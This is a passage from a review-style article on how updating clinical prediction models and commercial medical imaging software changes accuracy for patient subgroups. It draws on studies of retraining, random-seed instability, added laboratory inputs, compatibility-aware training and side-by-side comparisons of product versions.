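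A falling readmission rate probably explains this. The rate declined from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the unchanged model came to overestimate risk and flagged too many patients. Lowering the risk estimates removed many false alarms but also some correct ones. More than nine in ten patients are not readmitted, so accuracy mostly reflects how well the model predicts their outcomes. A nurse who used the updated model's flags to decide whom to telephone after surgery would have missed more of the patients who were later readmitted, even though the model was more accurate overall.

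The results by sex and race are mixed:

| Model and measure | Groups | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Returned to about its 2013 size |
| Death, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both |
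| Readmission, accuracy | Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration | Women and men | Narrowed | Stable |

The gap between two groups can widen without either group getting worse, as the last row shows. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the two groups became more alike. Updating repaired the calibration for men, which brought back the old difference. Davis and colleagues correctly describe this as restoring a fairness gap, but women were no worse off than before. The researchers think men probably benefited more because there were more of them. Men had 91% of the operations, so a program that looks for errors in the whole population will mostly find and correct errors that affect men.

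Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model appear to favour a group whose cases it misses more often. In 2013 the readmission model was 10 points more accurate for women than for men but 14 points less sensitive, so among patients who were going to be readmitted, women were less likely than men to be flagged. Women had lower rates of all three complications, and a model can be accurate for a low-risk group largely by leaving its members unflagged.

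Across a decade of updates to three models, Davis and colleagues report no clear case in which an update lowered accuracy for a sex or racial group. This is reassuring about mild recalibration but offers little evidence about replacing a model altogether. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and they regard the study as exploratory.

### Retraining on another hospital's X-rays

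The largest losses came from a 2024 chest X-ray experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained a model at each of three American hospitals to detect a collapsed lung. They then continued training each model separately for each of the other two hospitals, using 5,000 images from the new hospital each time, and tested the six updated models at both their new and original hospitals.

AUROC rose in all six cases at the new hospital, by 0.075 on average, but fell in all six at the original hospital, by 0.176 on average. In the worst case, a model from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston was updated with images from the National Institutes of Health, and its AUROC in Boston fell from 0.878 to 0.610. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

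Here the subgroup is a hospital. Catastrophic forgetting almost certainly caused the drops, since the further training included no images from the original hospital. Chance is unlikely to explain them, because each model was an average of five copies trained from different random starting values, and the drops were far larger than the uncertainty in the test.

A supplier that tested these updates only at the new hospital would have seen an improvement every time. But a careful supplier would probably have made them differently. Wu and colleagues used a fixed number of training steps, did not adjust the settings, and did not try mixing old images with the new ones, which is an obvious way to limit forgetting. They suggest that one model may struggle to serve hospitals that differ so much. The experiment is consistent with that, but testing it properly would have required training a model on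 images from both hospitals together. The experiment does show how much accuracy a model can lose on old patients when the developer leaves them out of an update.

### Retraining with nothing new

Some flips would occur even if the developer changed nothing on purpose, as they did between the two copies of one image network that Yan and colleagues compared. Running the same program on the same data with a new random seed gives a somewhat different model. The seed is a number that fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the cases.

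Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, measured this with the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients. They trained the same network ten times on the same data to predict emergency admissions in the next 30 days. The AUROC stayed at about 0.91, but the list of highest-risk patients changed from run to run. They compared lists with the Jaccard index:

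Jaccard index = patients on both lists / patients on either list

If two lists of 30 share 20 names, 40 patients appear on at least one of them and the index is 20/40, or 0.5. Short lists overlapped less than long ones, which is a problem for a clinic whose one care manager can phone only the few patients at the top.

The make-up of the lists also changed. Across the ten runs, the share of women in the top 30 varied by 10 percentage points, or about three patients. The share of White patients varied by about 10 points, that of Asian patients by 6 and that of Black patients by 4. All ten runs had the same information. If a hospital had replaced one version with another, an auditor could easily have concluded that something in the new version's training data made it treat women differently.

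More recent work separates the effect of random seeds from the effect of new data. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times, first on a different sample of patients each time and then on one fixed sample with different seeds. In their simulated data the true risks are known. They looked at patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, and measured the range that contained the middle 95% of the predictions for such a patient:

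| Model | New sample of 500 patients | Same 500 patients, new seed | New sample of 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 49 points | 14 points | 15 points |

The two models were almost equally accurate, at about 73%. With 500 patients, the range from seeds alone is a little over a quarter as wide as the range from new samples, so Miller and Blume's description of the two effects as comparable for neural networks seems too strong. Still, the 14-point range from seeds is enough to move a patient across a treatment threshold. The logistic regression doesn't vary with the seed, because its training method always reaches the same answer from the same data.

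A repeat of the experiment used records from a trial of heart-attack treatments, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. Neural networks again gave less stable predictions, but mostly for patients whose risk was far above the 7% threshold. A patient whose predicted risk moves from 30% to 40% is above the threshold either way, so the recommendation would stay the same.

To show that a kind of update tends to harm a group, researchers need to train each version several times and check that the group's accuracy falls by more than it varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. A clinic, however, receives only one of the possible models. If that model is worse at detecting unpigmented melanomas, patients will suffer the consequences even if the cause was an unlucky seed and the next training run would have been fine. Chance in training can therefore cause a real loss that the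 new data didn't cause, whereas chance in the test cases can make a model look worse than it is.

Developers can reduce this variation by training several copies and averaging their outputs. When Lopez-Martinez and colleagues averaged ten networks, the variation in the share of women fell from 10 points to 5 and the AUROC did not change. The hospital then has to store and run ten models instead of one.

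### Training the new version to keep the old one's successes

Averaging makes a model steadier without using any information about the version it replaces. A developer can also reward the new version for getting the same cases right that the old one did.

In 2023, Ötles and colleagues introduced rank-based compatibility, a measure for models that rank patients. It uses every pair of one patient who died and one who survived. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who died the higher score.

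rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranked correctly

In one of their illustrations there are 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 of them correctly and the new one 28, so AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. But the new version gets one of the old version's 26 pairs wrong, which makes compatibility 25/26, or 0.96. The lowest it could have been is 24/26, if both of the new version's errors had been on pairs that the old version got right. In general,

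lowest possible compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

To reward compatibility during training, they minimise a weighted sum:

loss = α × prediction error + (1 − α) × (1 − compatibility)

The prediction error is the usual penalty, which grows as a predicted risk gets further from the patient's outcome. With α at 1 the developer ignores the old version, and with α at 0 only compatibility matters. The count defined above can't be used directly in this formula because training makes tiny adjustments to the model. Most of these leave every pair in the same order, so the count stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction is better. Ötles and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth curve. A pair contributes nearly 1 if the patient who died scores much higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and nearly 0 if the patient who died scores much lower. They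 weight each pair by the old version's value on the same curve, so the pairs it ranked correctly by the widest margin count most.

They tested this by predicting deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-III records. In each of 40 repetitions, they trained an old model on data from 1,000 patients and an updated one on data from 5,000 others, then compared the two on another 2,577 patients. For comparison, they also trained 150 ordinary updates and chose the best by a score that weighted AUROC and compatibility equally. With α at 0.5, the new loss raised compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). AUROC changed by −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011).

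With this gain, the update broke about a third fewer of the pairs that the old version had right, 34 in 1,000 instead of 53. The loss of AUROC is harder to judge. Ötles and colleagues describe AUROC as maintained because the fall was not statistically significant, but the interval includes a loss of as much as 0.03. Suppose the old version ranks 800 out of 1,000 pairs correctly. A gain of 0.019 preserves about 15 of them, yet the new version gets 9 fewer pairs right in total, so it must have corrected about 24 fewer of the old version's mistakes. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm the unexpected errors do. The result also depends on the choice of α and of the selection rule. Ötles and colleagues tried 121 combinations, and 57 of them improved compatibility significantly without a significant loss of AUROC.

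The experiment split patients at random, not by date, so the old and new training data came from the same population. This imitates an update in which the developer has only collected more data. After a real change in patients or cameras, some of the old version's correct answers may depend on patterns that no longer hold, and keeping those answers could do more harm.

The idea appeared earlier outside medicine. In 2020, Yan and colleagues introduced a penalty for departing from the old version as part of what they call positive-congruent training. They also tried simply giving extra weight to the training cases that the old version got right, but this lowered negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7%, compared with 2.4% for the penalty. Averaging many networks for both the old and the new version reduced negative flips to 1.7%, but required about sixteen times as many parameters.

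Later work pursued the same aim with language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports 40% fewer negative flips on classification tasks when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but only 1% to 5% fewer when the new model was much better. If the same is true of clinical models, compatibility training would help least with major upgrades, when clinicians probably most need to know what has changed.

None of these methods protects a small group by itself. An overall compatibility of 0.966 means that the update broke 3.4% of the pairs the old version got right, and these could in principle include all such pairs for a group with 3% of the deaths. A developer could calculate the group's compatibility separately or add a term for it to the loss. Ötles and colleagues suggest adapting their measure to individual users in future work. For the dermatologist, this would mean counting only patients like hers.

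### Which patients count as a group

Bilionis and colleagues compared children by sex, age, education and income. Davis and colleagues compared patients by sex and race, as did Lopez-Martinez and colleagues. These comparisons are important and easy to make from hospital records. But the dermatologist's unpigmented melanomas are a type of disease that occurs in men and women, rich and poor, so a model could get much worse at detecting them without any clear change in the figures for those groups.

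Researchers could use the same methods to replay records by disease subtype. The surgical records identify each procedure, so they could check whether updating the pneumonia model helped patients who had abdominal surgery and harmed those who had heart surgery. Davis and colleagues say future monitoring should consider clinical subgroups. Sample size would soon become a problem, however. Even with 1.74 million operations, Davis and colleagues had too few patients in each quarter to study any racial groups other than Black and White. For skin lesions, someone would also have to label the subtypes first.

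The models are another reason for caution. Most of these experiments use methods such as logistic regression to predict future events from tables of patient data, whereas a skin-lesion product analyzes photographs with a much larger network. Only the collapsed-lung experiment closely resembles that kind of product. Manufacturers can also test several candidate updates and discard the ones that do badly, while a researcher replaying old records usually keeps every update to study it. Losses could therefore be more common in these experiments than in products on sale, although a manufacturer can discard an update for harming a group only if it has tested the update on that group.

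## An experiment that adds a test only some patients have had

The retraining experiments all kept the model's inputs the same. An update that adds an input, such as a blood test, divides patients into those who have the new information and those who don't. An auditor who compares results by sex, race or diagnosis could easily overlook this division. Siddappa and colleagues studied it in emergency departments, where doctors order blood tests for most but not all patients.

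### Two updates trained on the same visits

The experiment used the records of 78,475 visits to one American emergency department. Three hours after a patient arrives, a model predicts whether the hospital will admit them. By then, 83% of patients had results from at least one common laboratory test. The rest, called untested here, may include some who were still waiting for results.

The old model uses information such as age, vital signs and urgency at arrival. Siddappa and colleagues trained two replacements on the same larger set of visits by other patients, randomly assigned from the same period. One replacement uses the old inputs. The other, the laboratory update, adds the test results and an indicator of whether the patient has any. Retraining alone changes predictions for some patients, so comparing the two replacements isolates the effect of the new input.

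Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores, about 4,700 of the 23,600 visits in a test set, so staff would have received the same number of alerts from either version. An admitted patient counts as caught by a version if it flagged their visit.

Before running this experiment, the researchers wrote down two hypotheses. They predicted that the laboratory update would reorder untested patients more than retraining did, and that it would catch fewer of the untested patients whom the hospital admitted. They had already seen fewer alerts for untested patients in an exploratory analysis of a different outcome. The stronger test is a replication on 100,000 stays at a second hospital. The researchers recorded four hypotheses before training any model there, and all four held. The recorded hypotheses are available only on request, so most readers have to trust the researchers that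 the hypotheses came first.

| | First hospital, retraining | First hospital, laboratory update | Second hospital, retraining | Second hospital, laboratory update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.805 |
| AUROC, untested patients only | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.758 | 0.755 |
| All admitted patients caught | 35.9% | 38.4% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| Untested admitted patients caught | 18.8% | 4.2% | 22.6% | 4.9% |

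The laboratory update did clearly better on the usual measures. It ranked patients more accurately, caught more of those ill enough to need a bed, and raised fewer false alarms. But of the roughly 889 untested patients in a test set at the first hospital who were later admitted, it flagged only 38, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. Flagging 20% of visits at random would have caught about 178, so ordinary retraining was no better than chance for these patients, and the laboratory update was far worse.

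The loss appeared at every list length from 5% to 50%, and in every group by race, age, sex and type of insurance. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the fixed-length list with a fixed risk threshold. With that threshold, the laboratory update flagged 23.2% of visits, more than the 20.0% that retraining flagged, but caught only 5.8% of the admitted patients who had not been tested.

The laboratory update made the model worse at ranking untested patients against tested ones. After retraining, an untested patient who needed admission scored higher than a tested patient who didn't 64% of the time. After the laboratory update, this fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Checking calibration would not have revealed the problem, because the update's average predicted risk for untested patients was 26.7%, closer to their actual admission rate of 22.7% than the 33.9% predicted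 after retraining. AUROC among untested patients would not have revealed it either, since it hardly changed.

### How untested patients lose their places

Doctors usually order a test because something worries them, so the lack of a test is evidence about a patient. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of a family doctor who doesn't measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient's risk of heart disease seems low. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), a study of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, reports that for 233 of 272 types of test, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival.

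Patients who haven't had a test can be at lower risk than the rest of their record suggests. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, fitted a model to intensive-care patients who had had a blood lactate test, using only information available for nearly everyone. The model predicted that 12.3% of the patients without the test would die in hospital, but 10.3% did. A model given an indicator of who has had a test can learn to lower the scores of those who haven't. In a linear model, the indicator lowers all their scores by the same amount, so they keep their order among themselves but rank lower relative to tested patients.

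The other mechanism is the change in weights described in Siddappa and colleagues' proof. Older patients were more likely to have laboratory results, and when those results were added to the model, its weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. An older untested patient therefore lost part of the score for age and had no test result to make up for it. Among pairs of untested patients that the old model had ranked correctly, retraining reversed the order of 4.0% and the laboratory update reversed 5.7%. The update also corrected more of the old model's errors among untested patients, but the slightly lower AUROC suggests they gained nothing overall.

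To separate the two mechanisms, the researchers trained versions with only part of the new data:

| What the update added | Correct pairs of untested patients reversed | Untested admitted patients caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary retraining) | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Random numbers in place of test results | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| The indicator only | 4.1% | 9.6% |
| The test results only | 5.7% | 11.6% |
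| Both | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The test results caused the extra reordering, since the indicator alone caused almost none. Siddappa and colleagues attribute the loss of alerts mainly to the indicator. This overstates its role a little, because untested patients lost 7.2 points with the test results alone and 9.2 with the indicator alone. The test results probably have this effect because they give the model new evidence that some tested patients are very ill. Those patients rise to the top of the list, while the model treats untested patients as if their results were average.

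This pattern did not hold for a different outcome, admission to intensive care or death. On a list of the top 5%, retraining caught 30.7% of the untested patients who became critically ill, and the laboratory update caught 22.7%. Adding only the indicator hardly changed the figure (29.3%), while adding only the test results produced the whole loss, so removing the indicator would not have helped these patients. But each test set contained only about 24 of them, so the loss amounts to two patients and the breakdown by cause is weak evidence. The loss is better established than its cause, because the share caught by a top-10% list also fell at the second hospital, from 38.4% to 31.2%, and that hospital had many more such patients.

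One reason for the difference between outcomes may be that admission is partly a doctor's decision. Doctors may order blood tests because they already expect to admit someone, in which case the indicator partly reflects that expectation. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* raises the general concern that a model using such indicators may only repeat a suspicion the doctor already has.

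Siddappa and colleagues repeated the admission experiment with boosted trees, a type of model that combines many small decision trees and can treat tested and untested patients differently. These models reordered untested patients no more than retraining did, but the share caught still fell from 20.3% to 6.0%. The researchers also added the text of chest X-ray reports to a model that already had laboratory results. This didn't improve the AUROC, and patients without an X-ray kept their order almost exactly as well as they did under retraining. Adding useless data seems to do little harm, so developers should worry most about updates that improve overall performance.

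### Remedies

Siddappa and colleagues compared several remedies, most of which change how the model scores patients. The figures are for admission at the first hospital.

| Version | AUROC | Correct pairs of untested patients reversed | Untested admitted patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 0.767 | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Laboratory update | 0.802 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| With the compatibility loss | 0.785 | 1.2% | 13.5% |
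| With the old score for untested patients | 0.798 | 0% | 13.9% |
| With the old model frozen | 0.797 | 0% | 7.3% |
| With separate thresholds | 0.802 | 5.7% | 18.7% |

The compatibility loss of Ötles and colleagues rewards an update for correctly ranking the pairs of patients that the old version ranked correctly. It preserved most of the order among untested patients, but it lost about half of the gain in AUROC and still caught fewer untested patients than retraining did. Keeping the old model's score for anyone without laboratory results preserved the order completely, and so did freezing the old model and adding a separate term for the new data. Neither method restored untested patients' places on the list, because tested patients could still move ahead of them.

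Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients address this directly. After ordinary retraining, untested patients received about 6% of the alerts. The researchers kept the laboratory update's scores but reserved the same share, about 280 of 4,700 places, for the untested patients with the highest scores. The remaining places went to the highest-scoring tested patients. Setting a lower risk threshold for untested patients worked equally well, and a hospital can do this if it uses thresholds instead of a fixed-length list.

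As expected, this restored the catch rate, because the update ranked untested patients against one another about as well as retraining did and they had as many places on the list as before. The very small loss for other patients was less predictable. The list caught 38.1% of all admitted patients, compared with 38.4% for the plain update and 35.9% for retraining. At the second hospital, separate thresholds caught 22.4% of untested admitted patients, almost the same as retraining, and 40.1% of all admitted patients.

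Separate thresholds did not fully restore the share of untested Black patients caught at the first hospital. Of those the hospital admitted, retraining had caught 14.2%, the plain update 3.9%, and separate thresholds 11.7%. Reserving places for untested patients as a whole doesn't control which of them get those places. However, each test set had about 63 admitted Black patients who were untested, so the remaining loss is between one and two patients. It was also the only clear shortfall among 13 groups, and the second hospital had no similar one, so it may be due to chance.

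Someone also has to choose how many places to reserve. Using the share from ordinary retraining preserves any unfairness in the old list. When the researchers doubled that share, the list included 32.2% of untested admitted patients and 37.2% of all admitted patients. The overall figure was still higher than with ordinary retraining.

Another common approach is to estimate the missing test results from those of similar patients. Delord shows why this can fail when doctors choose whom to test. In the intensive-care data, filling in lactate values for untested patients overestimated their risk of death by 2.0 points, about the same error as leaving lactate out. He recommends recalibrating tested and untested patients separately. That would correct the predicted risks, but it wouldn't necessarily help untested patients get alerts. In the emergency department, their predicted risks were too high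 before the update, and correcting those predictions moved these patients down the list.

### Is the exchange worth it?

At the first hospital, the laboratory update caught about three more tested patients for every additional untested patient it missed. The ratio at the second hospital, calculated from its figures, was about 1.9 to 1. A health service might accept either tradeoff, since every patient counted needed admission.

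But these ratios overstate how necessary the loss is. Much of the benefit comes from ranking tested patients better against one another, and a hospital keeps that benefit if it uses separate thresholds. The choice is then between using the new model with separate thresholds and using it with a single list. At the first hospital, moving from separate thresholds to a single list would catch about 170 more tested patients and 130 fewer untested ones, or 1.3 more tested patients caught for each additional untested patient missed. At the second hospital, the ratio would be about 1.2.

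There is a serious argument for the single list. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that one threshold for everyone gives the best decision for each person if the scores equal the true risks and the costs and benefits are the same for all. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves a similar result for scores calibrated within each group. Ordinary retraining overestimated the risk of untested patients, so some of them were on the list only because of that error. The first hospital admitted about 60% of the roughly 280 untested patients flagged after ordinary retraining, compared with 80% of everyone on the list.

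This argument assumes that catching a tested patient and catching an untested one do equal good, and that assumption is its weak point in an emergency department. A tested patient already has a doctor concerned enough to order blood tests, while an alert may be the first sign that an untested patient needs attention. If catching an untested patient does more than about 1.3 times as much good as catching a tested one, separate thresholds are better at the first hospital, leaving aside about 40 extra false alarms. A difference that large seems quite possible, but Siddappa and colleagues did not measure the benefit of an alert, and they say the question needs a prospective study.

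Fairness between groups also matters, because doctors don't test all groups equally. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients by age, sex, complaint and urgency. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which is also the source of Siddappa and colleagues' second dataset, 61.3% of the Black patients and 63.0% of the White patients had a blood count. Troponin tests, which check for heart damage, were more common among the Black patients (19.3%) than the White patients (17.2%). These differences are small, but they suggest that the test an update adds affects which groups are most exposed to a loss of accuracy.

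### How far the result carries over

The study is a preprint, and its updates are simulations on old records. No clinician saw the alerts, so a patient missing from a list did not necessarily come to harm. A doctor might have noticed how ill the patient was without any alert, or blood results arriving half an hour later might have moved the patient up the list.

The models are also simple, and Siddappa and colleagues did not test the large neural networks that combine images with other data. Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that such networks have a related weakness. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) reports that networks trained on text and images together did worse on text alone than networks trained only on text. On one dataset, they scored 78.1 compared with 80.4 on F1, an accuracy score out of 100. The experiment did not test whether cases with images moved ahead of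 cases without them.

The gain from an update like this may not last if doctors change whom they test. In Groenwold's simulation, a model that used the absence of a test as a predictor had an AUROC of 0.70 while doctors kept the same testing habits. When the test was missing for a random half of patients, the AUROC fell to 0.54. An emergency department that tested more patients because of the alerts could weaken the pattern the model relied on.

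For some diseases, a hospital couldn't measure the loss of accuracy. Admission and death appear in the records whether or not a patient has had a blood test, but some diagnoses depend on one. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often label untested patients as free of the disease. If an update stopped flagging untested patients who had the disease, those errors would count as correct answers.

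The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has a related limitation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found the model's second version more accurate than the first at all four health systems studied. On the developer's advice, the researchers discarded the new version's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were too variable. Depending on the health system, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score in time. The old version had no such restriction, but the researchers left these patients out of its results too, to keep the comparison consistent, so the study can't show whether the old version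 would have caught any of them.

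## Side-by-side tests of old and new versions of commercial products

An independent group can measure the effect of a manufacturer's own update by running the old and new versions of the product on the same stored images with known diagnoses. As in the retraining experiments, using the same images rules out differences between patients as the cause of any change in accuracy.

The published comparisons mostly show gains. None shows a group of patients for whom a product clearly became worse at telling disease from health. But the new versions of two tuberculosis products gave quite different results from the old ones at the same threshold, and an update to breast-screening software improved its overall accuracy without helping it find the cancers that radiologists had missed.

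### Tuberculosis software in Bangladesh

In places with few radiologists, tuberculosis programmes use software to score chest X-rays, and people whose X-rays score above a threshold have a sputum test. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two versions each of the Dutch product CAD4TB and the Indian product qXR. The 12,890 X-rays came from people aged 15 or over with symptoms who visited one of three screening centres in Dhaka. Everyone gave a sputum sample, whatever their X-ray looked like, and 4,308 tested positive. The manufacturers never had access to the images.

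| Version | AUROC | Specificity when sensitivity is about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 6 | 0.823 | 61.4% |
| CAD4TB 7 | 0.903 | 72.8% |
| qXR 2 | 0.872 | 66.8% |
| qXR 3 | 0.906 | 74.2% |

Qin and colleagues also divided the patients by age, sex, history of tuberculosis and how they had come to the centre. AUROC rose for both products in every subgroup, though some subgroups gained less than others. The new qXR was significantly better than the old one for people aged 25 and over but not for younger people, while the new CAD4TB was significantly better in all three age groups. No version's performance differed significantly between men and women.

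The new versions kept some of the old weaknesses. All four versions did worse on older people and on people who had had tuberculosis before. For the latter, AUROC ranged from 0.706 to 0.841 depending on the version, compared with 0.846 to 0.918 for everyone else. Scars from an old infection can look like active disease, and radiologists had the same difficulty, with a specificity of 37.6% for these patients and 67.2% for the rest. All versions also did better on walk-in patients than on those referred by private doctors. All except CAD4TB 7 did significantly worse on patients referred by public clinics than on walk-ins.

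Qin and colleagues report sensitivity by subgroup for the radiologists but not for the software, and a subgroup's sensitivity can't be worked out from its AUROC. Their study therefore can't show whether older people with tuberculosis, for example, became less likely to get a sputum test.

### Lunit's software in Vietnam

*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested versions 3.1 and 3.9 of a South Korean product on the X-rays of 2,708 people from a screening campaign in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. The gain was largely among people with a history of tuberculosis (0.67 to 0.73), while AUROC for people without one was 0.81 with both versions. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.76 for men. For women, it fell from 0.80 to 0.79, a difference well within chance.

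They then combined age, sex and history to make eight smaller groups. Older men with past tuberculosis gained most, from 0.63 to 0.72. The largest fall was among younger women with past tuberculosis, from 0.90 to 0.81. That group had 54 women, only three of whom had the disease, so a drop of 14 places in the ranking for one of those three would account for the whole fall. The same fall in a larger group would be alarming.

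Most people in the test set had a sputum test only because a radiologist thought their X-ray looked like tuberculosis. People who had the disease but a normal-looking X-ray would therefore usually be missing, so an update could get worse at finding them without affecting the figures. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The Dhaka study largely avoided it by testing everyone.

### Keeping the old threshold

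Programmes often keep their existing threshold when they install an update. Codlin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.217, which gave the old version a sensitivity of about 90%, and then applied the same threshold to the new version.

| Version and threshold | People with tuberculosis flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sputum tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 at 0.217 | 253 of 280 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
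| 3.9 at 0.217 | 270 of 280 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| 3.9 at 0.480 | 253 of 280 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The update raised scores for people with and without tuberculosis, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. If the programme had kept the old threshold, it would have found 17 more people with the disease but needed 570 more tests, or about 34 for each extra case. Some programmes might accept that, but a laboratory that had planned for 1,568 tests might not be able to do 2,138.

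Raising the threshold to 0.480 removed most of the difference. It also removed the benefit, because the new version then found as many people as the old one but needed slightly more tests. The AUROC had risen because the new version was better at sensitivities between 25% and 75%, but a screening programme would not normally choose a threshold that misses at least a quarter of cases.

Keeping the same threshold had the opposite effect with CAD4TB. At a threshold of 60, sensitivity fell from 92% with version 6 to 88% with version 7, while the share of people who could skip the sputum test rose from 43% to 55%. Qin and colleagues modelled a programme that screens 20,000 people, 19% of whom have tuberculosis. In that programme, the update would miss about 150 more people with the disease, but staff would mainly notice the lighter workload from about 2,400 fewer sputum tests.

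This happened even though version 7 gave most people with tuberculosis higher scores, raising the median from 81 to 97. The lowest-scoring tenth, however, scored below 61 with version 6 and below 50 with version 7. Qin and colleagues don't say what these people had in common. They could be a recognisable type of patient, or those with the faintest signs on the X-ray.

The qXR update hardly changed the scores of people with tuberculosis, and the threshold for 90% sensitivity went from 61 to 60. A clinic therefore can't tell in advance whether an update will require a new threshold unless the manufacturer tells it, and Codlin and colleagues report that developers have given little guidance. To find the new threshold, a programme can screen without the software until it has enough confirmed cases, or adjust the threshold in steps while using the software. It may have to repeat this after every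 update. Neither tuberculosis study checked whether a single new threshold restored sensitivity in each subgroup.

Updates to other equipment can cause the same problem. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a British case in which new software on the mammography machine tripled the share of women whom the AI would have recalled, although the AI itself had not changed. A new threshold lowered this share from 47.7% to 13.0%. A paired comparison on images from before the upgrade would not have revealed the problem.

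### Breast cancers that radiologists missed

The most informative comparison for a specialist comes from breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and about a tenth get a 10. Radiologists had found a cancer at screening in 737 cases. Another 200 women had an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found it.

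| Cancers | Number | Scored 10 by version 1.7 | Scored 10 by version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 737 | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Both kinds, grade 1 | 237 | 192 (81.0%) | 213 (89.9%) |
| Both kinds, grade 2 | 311 | 248 (79.7%) | 258 (83.0%) |
| Both kinds, grade 3 | 218 | 153 (70.2%) | 154 (70.6%) |

AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928 for all cancers and from 0.949 to 0.976 for those found at screening. Since the healthy women are practically the same in both calculations, the figure for all cancers is a weighted average of the figures for screen-detected and interval cancers. This implies an AUROC for interval cancers of about 0.76 with the old version and 0.75 with the new one, a difference within rounding error. All of the improvement therefore came from cancers that radiologists had found without the software.

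The last three rows are totals from Larsen and colleagues' breakdown of invasive cancers with a recorded grade. Grade 3 cancers look the most abnormal under the microscope and tend to grow fastest. The number of cancers given the top score did not fall in any grade after the update, but it rose by 21 for grade 1 and by only one for grade 3.

The number of interval cancers with the top score of 10 was almost unchanged, but many individual scores changed. Of the 90 that scored 10 with the old version, 66 still did after the update and 24 did not, while 23 others rose to 10. Backward compatibility was therefore 0.73, compared with 0.98 for cancers found at screening. Chance may explain part of the low compatibility, because some interval cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening, and a few of these would have scored 10 by luck, as one in ten examinations does. Still, a radiologist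 who used the top score as a prompt to look again would have lost that prompt for 24 cancers.

Triple-negative cancers are aggressive and harder to treat. Among the 21 that were interval cancers, the number with the top score fell from 9 to 6. Among the 30 found at screening, it rose from 22 to 26. With so few cases, neither change is good evidence of a trend.

The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (963 of 3,071, up from 774). Perhaps the update brought the software closer to the radiologists' judgement, including their mistakes. That would make it less useful as a second opinion, but the study didn't test this.

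Another breast-screening comparison had more favourable results. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a summary of a 2025 study by Taib and colleagues, reports that accuracy on a British set of test mammograms stayed the same or improved across updates. The summary doesn't report interval cancers separately.

### Bone scans of men and women

VSBONE is a Japanese program for detecting cancer that has spread to the bones. The manufacturer trained version 2.1 on men with prostate cancer, then added women with breast cancer for version 3.0. *Evaluating the Impact of Sex-Specific Artificial Intelligence on Bone Metastasis Detection* (Toilybayeva, Ideguchi and Kudo, 2026) compared the two versions on 1,421 scans from a hospital in Nagasaki.

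| Patients | Sensitivity, old and new | Specificity, old and new | AUROC, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.1%, 85.8% | 79.6%, 81.3% | 0.866, 0.895 |
| Men | 82.0%, 79.7% | 83.9%, 86.4% | 0.886, 0.897 |
| Women | 77.3%, 79.1% | 73.9%, 86.7% | 0.823, 0.871 |

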